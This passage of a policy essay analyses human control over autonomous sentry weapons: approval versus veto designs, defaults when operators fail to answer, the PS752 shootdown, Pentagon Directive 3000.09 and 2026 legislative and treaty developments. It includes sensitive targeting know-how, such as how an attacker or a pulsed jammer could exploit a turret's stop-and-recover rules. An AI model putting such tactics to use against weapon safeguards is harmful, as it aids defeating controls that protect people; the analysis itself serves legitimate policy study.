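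The numbers are hypothetical, but the comparison is fair, since armies do drop bombs on such buildings. One objection is that the bomb kills the janitor incidentally, whereas the drone selects the janitor as a target. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and only carries out a process, and that the commander has aimed it at the command center. On this view, the janitor's death is incidental in both cases.

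This reply doesn't work at the fence, where there is no command center and the person is the only target. If the software is wrong about the person, the shot has no lawful target. The alternative is also different, because no one would otherwise have bombed the shepherd.

Because the turret's operator sits in safety, the software alone should be compared with the software plus an operator who checks its proposals, not with a frightened soldier. If commanders must choose the feasible method that kills fewer civilians, as Wood says, they must keep the operator's check whenever it would spare more people than it endangers. In Reynolds's experiment, where mistakes were easy to see, attentive participants caught at least three quarters of them. The software flags ten harmless people for every attacker, and an operator who did as well at the fence would spare seven or eight of them.

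## What should happen when time runs out and nobody has answered

An attentive operator can spare many harmless people, but only by answering. When nobody answers, the outcome depends on the default on silence.

### One thousand alerts

Suppose the turret proposes 1,000 shots, 50 of them wrong because the target is unlawful. An operator who answers rejects 60 percent of the wrong proposals, a lower rate than in Reynolds's experiment, and approves all the right ones.

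If the operator answers every proposal, the gun fires 20 wrong shots under either design, because the operator misses 40 percent of the 50 wrong proposals. Now suppose that 20 percent of both right and wrong proposals go unanswered. Of these 200 proposals, 10 are wrong and 190 are right. The other 800 include 40 wrong ones, and the operator misses 16 of those. The gun therefore fires 16 wrong shots under the approval design and 26 under the veto design, because the veto design also lets it fire on the 10 wrong proposals that nobody answered.

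| | Wrong shots | Right shots | Real threats the gun holds fire on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert answered, either design | 20 | 950 | 0 |
| 20% unanswered, approval | 16 | 760 | 190 |
| 20% unanswered, veto | 26 | 950 | 0 |

The two designs produce identical results until somebody fails to answer, so the default on silence is all that separates them.

Under the approval design, the gun fires fewer wrong shots with an inattentive operator (16) than with an attentive one (20), but this doesn't mean the inattentive operator is doing a better job. An operator who answered none of the 1,000 alerts would approve no wrong shots but would also stop no attackers. An army therefore can't judge an approval design by its wrong shots alone. Under a veto design, the gun would fire all 50 wrong shots if the operator answered none of the same alerts.

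### When each cost dominates

In this example, the veto design stops 190 threats and fires 10 wrong shots, so it does less harm overall only if a wrong shot causes less than 19 times the harm that a right shot prevents. This is the earlier threshold formula applied to the unanswered proposals.

The operator's skill doesn't affect this comparison, because it affects only the proposals that get an answer. The share of proposals that go unanswered doesn't affect it either. If that share doubled to 40 percent, the veto design would add 20 wrong shots and 380 right ones, and the ratio would still be 19 to 1. Better operators and more reliable links make the default matter less often, but they don't help determine which default is better.

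The choice depends instead on how many unanswered proposals are wrong and how much harm would follow from holding fire. Five percent is an optimistic estimate of the share that are wrong. The detector in the earlier example flagged about ten harmless people for every attacker on a quiet night at the fence. At that rate, two hundred unanswered proposals would include about 182 harmless people and 18 attackers. Firing on all of them would make sense only if stopping one attacker prevented more than ten times the harm of killing an innocent person.

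The unanswered proposals also probably contain more than their share of mistakes, because operators can answer quickly when the picture is clear and may hesitate when it isn't. If 30 of the 200 were wrong instead of 10, the break-even ratio would fall from 19 to less than 6.

Holding fire is much less dangerous if someone else can still act. Suppose each unanswered proposal goes to a second operator, who answers 80 percent of them and is as skilled as the first. The approval design then fires about three more wrong shots, but the number of real threats that nobody answers falls from 190 to 38. This works only if the two operators fail to answer for different reasons. If both depend on the same cable, a break in it prevents either from answering.

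An incoming rocket leaves no time to consult a second operator, and a gun that fires at a bird by mistake wastes some ammunition and drops some debris. Failing to stop a rocket would do more harm than firing by mistake, so firing is a reasonable default when nobody answers, if the area is clear. But a fast target doesn't always justify that default. A missile battery beside an airport may also have only seconds to stop an attack, yet one wrong shot could kill more people than the attack would have.

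### A cautious rule

For a weapon that may fire at people, or at vehicles and aircraft with people inside, these comparisons favor a cautious rule with five parts:

1. Every firing condition must be true at the moment of firing.
2. A condition that the system cannot assess counts as failed.
3. If any condition fails, the sequence stops.
4. If the decision window ends without an answer, the system holds fire. It may keep tracking the target, alert other people or take non-lethal steps.
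5. An operator can override the sequence at every step, and the system confirms to the operator that the override has worked.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a similar idea in US policy. Under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon that couldn't complete an attack as its operators intended was supposed to either end the attack or ask for more human input. This doesn't clearly rule out a veto design, because a commander may have intended the gun to fire if nobody answered.

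Earlier checks may be out of date by the time the warnings end. Even a check made just before firing leaves a gap before the bullet or missile arrives, and a person may raise their hands in surrender during it. The gap is much longer for a missile than for a gun, so a missile's operator should keep checking after launch if the missile can still be diverted.

**If the result of a check is unknown, the check counts as failed.** This follows the legal presumption of civilian status, and it keeps a covered camera from making the gun more likely to fire. But something is always unknown. No thermal camera can establish that a person is not a medic, for example, so a strict reading would stop the gun from ever firing at a person on its own. That is acceptable at a fence, where a human can take over the judgment. The rule would be nearly useless to an army that wanted a weapon to attack people while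 out of contact with its operators. Supporters of such weapons would see this as a defect, while opponents would see it as the purpose of the rule.

**The sequence should stop if any condition fails**, even if the others score highly. If the software averaged the scores, near certainty that the target was a person might outweigh the fact that the person's hands were up.

Attackers could exploit this part of the rule. Someone walking toward the fence at 1.4 meters a second could raise both hands just before each decision window ended, wait for the sequence to stop, and walk on. A full sequence lasts 45 seconds, long enough to walk 63 meters, so the attacker could reach the fence after six interrupted sequences without being fired on. But the walk would take nearly five minutes, and guards who had seen the first two interruptions would have good reason to investigate. The rule therefore needs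 people who will follow up when a sequence stops.

Momentary faults can also interrupt the decision window. A turret that checks 25 times a second makes 375 checks in 15 seconds. If each check has an independent 1 percent chance of failing from something like a gust of rain, only about 2 percent of decision windows will pass uninterrupted. Designers will be tempted to ignore brief failures, but a real surrender may look like one at first.

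If nobody answers an alert before time runs out, the system should hold fire. The lack of a response reflects the state of the operator or the link and isn't evidence against the person at the fence. Meanwhile, the system can turn on floodlights, close a gate, wake a second operator or tell the guards to take cover, all of which make holding fire less dangerous.

Anyone who adopts this rule must accept that some attackers will still get through when nobody answers. If every unanswered alert passes to a second operator and most of them concern shepherds, that operator will learn to ignore the alerts too. Non-lethal steps also need limits, since a floodlight could dazzle a driver who was about to stop.

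The weapon should confirm that it has received a stop command, because otherwise the operator can't tell a command that never arrived from one that worked. Operators also need to know what the weapon is about to do. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the tactical director apparently didn't know that the system would fire when its launchers came to ready status.

An enemy who breaks into the link could use the operator's override to stop the gun. That risk is tolerable if the override can only halt the gun or return it to an earlier step. If the override could also make the gun fire when a condition for firing had not been met, an intruder or a frightened operator could bypass every other part of the rule. The operator should therefore be able to stop the gun with one action but have to repeat the whole sequence to restart it.

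### Losing permission at once and regaining it slowly

In an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a way to handle conditions for attack that fail and then seem to recover. In his example, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it finds a target) is flying inside an area that a commander has approved. Its link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the ground, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns. If one good reading is enough to restore permission, an enemy who can manipulate the readings can influence when the weapon may fire.

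Oktenli's answer is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." The weapon would lose permission as soon as one condition failed, and a single good reading wouldn't be enough to restore it. Engineers call this kind of asymmetry hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, which keeps it from switching constantly around 20.

An army would write the rule separately for each weapon, in four parts:

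1. It defines what must be true for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking, proposing a target or firing.
2. It makes any failure of a required condition take effect immediately, and requires lasting evidence before permission returns.
3. It ties the regained permission to the evidence that earned it, so that the permission lapses if, for example, the target track or the software version changes before the shot.
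4. It has testers attack the recovery process itself, for instance with pulses of interference, while they record what the weapon may do at each moment.

Oktenli sets no standard recovery time, because a short-range defense under mass attack needs a different one from a munition flying near civilians.

The third part would matter most at the fence. If the operator approves a shot and the person then disappears behind a shed, the approval should lapse, even if a shape comes out on the other side three seconds later.

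Lasting evidence protects well against random noise. If interference gives each reading a one in five chance of looking good by accident, a single good reading will soon occur. Ten readings in a row will all look good only about once in 10 million tries (0.2¹⁰), if the readings are independent. But a false signal that an enemy designed to look good can look good in all ten, so Oktenli also suggests corroboration from an independent source or fresh input from an operator.

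One objection to holding fire is that the enemy will jam the weapon continuously to stay safe from it. Oktenli replies that firing on unreliable information doesn't defeat the jamming and only "converts uncertainty into permission". Planners should instead decide beforehand what the weapon may still do when conditions are bad. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, observe, follow a target, relay messages or return to a set place. Planners could still allow attacks on some types of target if several onboard sensors agreed.

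This is a good reason not to fire blind, but much of the objection still holds. An enemy who only wants to avoid being shot at succeeds if the weapon keeps watching but doesn't shoot.

Slow recovery also lets a jammer succeed while transmitting less. If permission returns only after 30 seconds of good readings, a one-second pulse every 30 seconds will prevent the gun from firing at any point in the night, although the jammer transmits only about 3 percent of the time. Oktenli argues against quick recovery because intermittent interference can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, but the same reasoning also counts against slow recovery.

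Quick recovery lets the enemy influence when the weapon can fire, while slow recovery lets the enemy keep it from firing. Slow recovery is usually the better choice if a mistake would kill a person. Guards at a fixed post can also take over from a jammed turret. The exception for targets that several sensors agree on is riskier, because sensors can share a flaw, and an army should probably not extend it to people. All this remains untested, since Oktenli's essay is an argument and reports no trials.

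### Flight 752 and the unanswered call

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air defense crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 about three minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops and expected the United States to strike back. The crew was operating a Tor-M1, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar. A human operator decided to fire. By Iran's account, the operator had called for instructions and received no answer.

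The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives the times to the second, with a margin of error of three seconds.

| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator detects a target |
| 25 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination center, but the message does not get through |
| 45 | The operator, having received no answer, fires a missile |
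| 63 | The missile detonates near the airliner |
| 75 | The operator fires a second missile |

Three days after the shootdown, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. But by Iran's own timeline, the operator fired 45 seconds after detecting the target and 20 seconds after the failed call. Iran's final report in 2021 changed some times by two seconds but kept the 20-second gap. Hajizadeh may have meant only part of the sequence. The operator may also have felt that time was running out, since he reportedly mistook the airliner for a cruise missile.

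The failed call is harder to check. Iran's investigators said that the center's recordings contained no such message. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), an inquiry that used classified intelligence, could not confirm that the operator made the call. It found no evidence of jamming and considered overload more likely, either of the network or of the people at the other end. It also noted that an outage should have affected other missile crews, and that Iran had reported no such problem.

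In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, a statement for Canada's Transportation Safety Board, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called Iran's version plausible but said that Iran had provided no evidence for it and had not explained why communications had failed. Canada was not neutral, since 55 of its citizens had died and it was seeking reparations. But Iran was investigating its own armed forces and left most military decisions out of its report. The outage remains possible but unproven, and Iran had an interest in claiming it.

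The sources agree more closely about what the operator should have done when no answer came. Under Iranian procedure, an operator who could not reach the center and had received no order to fire was not authorized to fire. Janes (2020), a defense news service, described this as a standing order to hold fire. The Canadian inquiry found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator fired without approval.

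Iran's rules therefore set up an approval design, with holding fire as the default. But the launcher could fire without the center's permission, so the default depended on a person obeying it in what Hajizadeh called a "war situation". Building the default into the launcher would have prevented this shot. But an overloaded network could then have disabled launchers around the capital on a night when their commanders expected an attack. No American attack came, so holding fire would have done no harm, but the operator could not have known that.

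Other parts of the cautious rule might also have saved the airliner. After the crew moved the launcher, nobody realigned its radar correctly, leaving it 107 degrees off by Iran's first account and 105 by its second. The airliner was approaching from the airport to the southeast, but on the radar it appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Experts told the Canadian inquiry that the error should not have affected the target's apparent speed or whether it seemed to be climbing. The operator thus had some evidence that didn't depend on the alignment, though the inquiry could not establish how precisely the launcher showed altitude.

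Global Affairs Canada concluded that the operator's superiors had also very likely missed several chances to notice that the launcher was reporting targets in the wrong place. Nine flights had left the same airport earlier that night, four of them after Iran says the crew moved the launcher. Janes added that the coordination center might have recognized the mistake if the call had got through, because it had cleared the flight.

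According to the experts, the operator could likely have stopped a missile from reaching the airliner after launch by cutting off the missile's radar guidance. He had about 18 seconds to do this with the first missile. But he still believed that the target was hostile and had no new information to change his mind, so the ability to override would not have helped by itself. After the first missile, he watched the target continue on its path and fired again.

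### Who answers for a mistaken override

The Tor operator fired when the procedure required him to hold. With a veto design at the fence, an operator could make the opposite mistake and stop a shot at a real attacker, who might then kill a guard.

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp expect armies to use autonomous weapons and want people to be able to intervene. They argue that nobody should be responsible for a bad result if the circumstances justified the intervention. If an unjustified intervention stops the system from working properly or causes unlawful harm, they think the person who intervened should be responsible.

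A Soviet officer once declined to report an apparent nuclear attack, although a computer showed incoming missiles and rated its data as highly reliable. The alarm was false. Had it been real, the same decision on the same evidence would have looked disastrous. This is a good reason to judge an override by what the operator could know at the time.

That standard is hard to apply fairly after a guard's death. An inquiry would have to ask what the picture showed, how long the operator had to look at it, and whether the army had trained operators to stop the gun when in doubt. Otherwise, it could easily conclude that the operator stopped the turret from "properly performing", in Jensen and Sharp's words.

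The prospect of blame can also change what operators do. If an operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the target is harmless, stopping the gun means a 70 percent chance of personally letting an attacker go, while doing nothing means a 30 percent chance of killing a harmless person with a shot the machine proposed. Even if an inquiry would blame both mistakes equally, doing nothing is safer for the operator, and in a veto design the gun fires unless the operator stops it. Jensen and Sharp also expect people to become more reluctant to overrule these systems as the systems become more accurate.

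When a weapon needs an operator's approval to fire, an operator who fears blame for a wrong shot can withhold approval, so the fear favors holding fire. In a veto design, where the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, fear of being blamed for stopping it can push the operator to stay silent. An army that uses a veto design could counter that pressure by protecting operators who stop the weapon in good faith.

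Making a weapon fire when it should hold deserves stricter treatment than stopping it, because nobody can undo a mistaken shot, while the guards may still have other ways to deal with an attacker after a mistaken stop. The Tor operator had no authority to fire even if the target had turned out to be a missile, so the case against him doesn't depend on hindsight.

In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over flight 752. Human Rights Watch (2023) said that the trial lacked any transparency and that the commander of the missile system received 13 years in prison, ten of them enforceable. The other nine received one to three years. DW, citing the Iranian judiciary's news site, reported that the commander had fired "contrary to orders" and received the maximum penalty because of the consequences. *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison* quotes the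 same site as blaming the shot on ignorance of the situation and a mistaken belief that the target was hostile.

Disobeying an order to hold fire is a personal fault. An honest mistake about a target may be one too, if the operator was careless, but it may also reflect a badly aligned radar, poor training or an overloaded network. The number of deaths depended largely on senior officials' decision to keep the airport open beside launchers on high alert.

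Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, wrote in the inquiry's preface that those officials must not hide behind "low-ranking scapegoats". Iran's aviation investigators had warned in 2020 that removing the people at fault would not prevent another accident if the causes of their error remained. Iran's responsibility as a state was still unresolved in March 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026) reported that the four countries were contesting Iran's appeal at the International Court of Justice over whether the council of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, could hear their case.

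To divide the blame fairly, investigators need a record of what the operator saw and did and how the weapon responded. Iran did not give the Canadian inquiry access to the launcher's recorders, so the inquiry could not check whether the operator had called the center, or what was on his screen when he decided to stop waiting.

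## What current law and policy require of the human

The Tor operator broke an Iranian rule when he fired without permission, but no treaty contains a general rule of that kind. The law of armed conflict, which binds every army at war, regulates attacks but does not expressly require a person to approve each shot. Lawyers disagree about whether it implies this requirement.

### What the law of armed conflict leaves open

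The argument depends on the wording of Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It places the duty to check, as far as feasible, that targets are lawful on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An army must also cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not lawful.

One side argues that only people can plan, decide or notice that something has become apparent, so a person must be able to judge the target once the weapon has found it. Sari points out that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon finds it, which supports this argument, but Sari doesn't conclude that the judge must be human.

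The other side replies that the law of war binds people but lets them choose how to comply. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes this position, stating that the law does not require weapons to make legal determinations. On this view, a commander who has good reason to expect a turret to fire only at lawful targets has complied, even if nobody watches the shot.

How often a human must decide depends on what counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle whether a turret's night on guard is one attack or several. If the whole night is one attack, the commander decides once, at dusk, but if every burst of fire is a separate attack, somebody may have to decide several times before dawn. The second reading fits a turret guarding a fence better, because at dusk no adversary is in view and one may never come. Ten rockets arriving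 together are easier to treat as a single event that requires one decision.

The Protocol also requires its parties to review each new weapon before adopting it, to check whether international law would forbid its use. The review covers the weapon and its expected uses, not a particular shot. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary international law binds them to the basic duties to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions.

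The law of armed conflict doesn't prescribe an approval, veto or automatic design. An operator may break the law by approving a shot without looking at the display, and using an automatic gun on a ship in an empty sea may be lawful. Outside armed conflict, the much stricter policing rules apply.

### How the Pentagon classifies the three designs

American policy is more specific. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. It doesn't cover mines, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

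The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version didn't require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version doesn't use the phrase either. It classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target.

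| Design | Pentagon category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets that an operator has selected | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Veto | Operator-supervised autonomous: selects and engages by itself, but operators can intervene | Yes, except for some defenses against objects |
| Automatic | Autonomous: selects and engages by itself | Yes, if it can kill |

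A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritize possible targets and point them out to the operator, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. An operator who approves a machine's proposal therefore apparently counts as having selected the target. Sharkey considers mere approval unacceptable and would say that the machine selected it.

A semi-autonomous weapon may also control the "timing of when to fire". If the operator at the fence picks out a person and the turret then counts down from 15 and shoots, the turret is semi-autonomous, because a human chose the target before the countdown started. The turret is autonomous if the software picks out the person and starts the same countdown, even if the operator has the same stop button.

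A commander can't keep a weapon out of the autonomous category just by describing its targets in advance. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class of targets, such as "anyone on foot in the strip after midnight", doesn't qualify.

The boundary is less clear when a group changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, presents a hypothetical in which a swarm of drones is sent against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation breaks up before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks, and some of those they find might never have belonged to the formation.

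The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not require the weapon to warn them before a particular shot or give them a minimum time to decide. A ship's crew might stop a malfunctioning gun after it has wasted a few hundred rounds and consider the damage acceptable. But a turret guarding a fence may kill a shepherd with its first burst. If its operator can only stop the second burst, the turret hardly meets the definition, although the Pentagon could still treat it as a fully autonomous weapon and send it for review.

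### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. That phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

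*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes an interpretation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. Sayler reads the phrase as requiring broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Under this reading, a human could assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

This is close to the Dutch "wider loop", and it would allow all three designs in principle. The word "appropriate" could still justify a strict requirement, since deciding whether to fire on a person who may be surrendering takes more judgment than deciding whether to fire on a missile. But the directive lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is enough, and outsiders have no fixed standard for checking that decision.

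The rules on operators' controls are more concrete. The interface must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Clearer status feedback might have prevented the second Patriot shootdown in 2003.

### What happens outside the set limits

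Like the 2012 version, the directive requires a weapon to stop or request more input from its operator if it can't complete an attack as intended. The 2023 text applies this to limits on time and area, and to other relevant constraints.

Suppose the commander has limited the turret at the fence to a strip 50 meters deep, and the person steps out of the strip with three seconds left on the countdown. The turret must stop or ask the operator for input. If the operator doesn't answer, it must hold fire. The directive therefore effectively requires an approval design for shots outside the set limits.

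Within the limits, Pentagon policy has no such rule, and a commander may intend the turret to fire if the operator doesn't respond. The Pentagon also doesn't treat holding fire as the goal. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, and expressly says this does not mean "never engaging targets".

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not begin selecting and attacking new targets if communications failed. The 2023 version dropped this rule. An autonomous weapon without a communications link must still stay within its limits, but the directive no longer has a separate rule for a semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator.

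### Senior review and its exceptions

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

The main exception to the review covers operator-supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that fire at "materiel targets" to defend an occupied base, ship or vehicle against time-critical or saturation attacks. A similar exception covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. An anti-drone turret like Bullfrog, used to guard a base, would probably qualify even if it fired without waiting for permission, as long as someone supervised it.

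A veto turret that fires at people doesn't qualify for the exception, however urgent the threat. If the Army bought the turret to shoot drones and later wanted to use it against people, the change would require a new review. Regional commanders must also make sure their forces don't use an exempt weapon outside the exception without approval.

The review covers weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A gun with the Super aEgis II's three modes would therefore need it, even if every unit planned to use the password-protected mode. This partly addresses Scharre's worry that a few lines of code can remove the human. But the requirement depends on whether the Pentagon intends the weapon to act autonomously in one of its modes, so a gun whose software could do so without an official mode may not need review. Just Security describes weapons that can technically carry out the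 whole attack but that armies operate as semi-autonomous. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly complete a full mission by itself, but its operator makes the final decision on each target.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defense policy act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days, with an unclassified account of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Congress could therefore learn of a turret after it had stood at a fence for a month, and the notice requirement does not give Congress the power to block the waiver.

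### The 2026 order to revise the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. Public sources don't show whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. Legislators may know more, because an earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

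The memorandum leaves unclear what an update would contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A veto fits that definition, and an off switch that works only after the first shot might too. The memorandum does not mention approval of individual shots.

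A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. There is some reason for the concern in Hegseth's own January AI strategy, where he accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik et al.).

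### Bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee responded in June by writing much of the 2023 policy into its draft of the annual defense bill. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), each weapon would need:

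- supervision by human operators, with enough data to monitor it
- a way to intervene or end its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of how it selected its targets

The draft would also make the senior review a legal requirement and set up a register of failures and near misses. It would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

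O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) that the amendment would effectively override a looser update of the directive by blocking the removal of humans from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. This is true only in a broad sense, because a turret that fires after 15 seconds of silence has a supervisor, a stop button and perhaps excellent records, and so could meet every item on the list. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. A legal requirement would still matter, because the Pentagon couldn't repeal it by issuing a new directive.

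Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further. A designated commander would need to have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" whenever a weapon used force. A weapon that could not stay within its limits would have to stop until an operator and a commander had assessed the problem. The bill would also restore a rule on lost communications and extend it to autonomous weapons. Under that rule, an unmanned system without a working link could not select and attack targets that an authorized human had not already selected.

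Even this bill doesn't clearly require approval of every shot. The Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander for each engagement "or class of engagements", so one decision could cover many shots. The communications rule similarly refers to "general classes" of targets that nobody has previously selected, so a commander might argue that selecting the class "people in the strip" beforehand is enough. To prevent this, the bill would need to add that a human must select the individual target.

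Neither the committee's list nor the design rules in Schiff's bill set a minimum decision time such as the five seconds ARI proposes. Congress had not enacted either text by early December.

### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

A supplier can also try to limit how its technology is used. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms, partly because Anthropic refused to let its model Claude operate in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute became a legal fight.

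The June memorandum makes such limits much harder to impose. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, say the second rule is widely considered a response to the Anthropic dispute.

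A contract offers only narrow protection to the person at the fence, because it binds one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from another. A sentry gun also doesn't need a large language model to detect a warm shape and count to 15.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Negotiators have been working on the same question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Jurist reported that most participating governments argued that the existing law of war was not designed for automated targeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

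Decisions at the conference required consensus, which gave every government a veto. Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons. It objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks went ahead informally. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of discussion. Stanciuc reports, citing two EU diplomats, that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. All three known sentry guns come from South Korea or Israel.

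The compromise gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the compromise as a significant step after more than ten years of talks, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both assessments are reasonable, because the experts now have to produce a text, but the governments that blocked a treaty in November can do so again.

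The experts already agreed by consensus in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation and train its operators. A commander sets these limits in advance. A 2025 version of their draft instrument also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the Americans' preferred word, "judgement", with the campaigners', "control". The phrase could require human approval for a weapon at a fence but only supervision for one on a ship, or it could let each army decide what its own context requires. If governments want the phrase to rule out a turret that fires when it gets no response, they will have to say so in the text.

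### What Washington and Beijing said in November

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to China's account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

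These statements create no legal duty, and they may commit the two governments to less than they suggest. A commander who switches on an automatic turret at dusk is "involved" in its decisions. China has also narrowly defined the weapons it objects to. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks lists the features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that no human intervenes during the whole task and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A turret with an off switch would lack the second feature. Still, other governments can quote the two presidents' public promise when the experts meet again.

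### Applying the rules to a missile, a vehicle and a person

The table shows whether American forces may use each design under existing law and the 2023 directive. "Yes" means the design is permissible, though a particular shot could still be unlawful.

| Setting | Approval | Veto | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching an occupied base or ship, no civilians nearby | Yes | Yes, without senior review | Yes, after senior review |
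| Vehicle approaching a checkpoint in wartime | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled; no amid civilian traffic |
| Person at a fence in wartime | Yes | Unsettled | Unsettled; no if civilians may come |
| Person at a fence in peacetime | Only against an imminent threat to life | Almost certainly no | No |

**The missile** is the easiest case. It is a lawful target and cannot surrender, and the directive's exception was written for this case. Waiting for human approval is legal but may be too slow. The exception does not apply if nobody supervises the gun, so the automatic design needs senior review. If an airliner might be nearby, the crew's duty to take precautions is much stricter, and a setting that was lawful in the open ocean may be unlawful near an airport.

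Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, makes a similar distinction between settings in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse them, but argues that a person must make the lethal decision in close combat on the ground, because a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

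In 2009, Ramos authorized the platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. The approval design failed even with good information and elite troops, and Ramos doesn't claim that people judge reliably. But Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision had been Ramos's own, and the operator of an unattended turret could not honestly say that.

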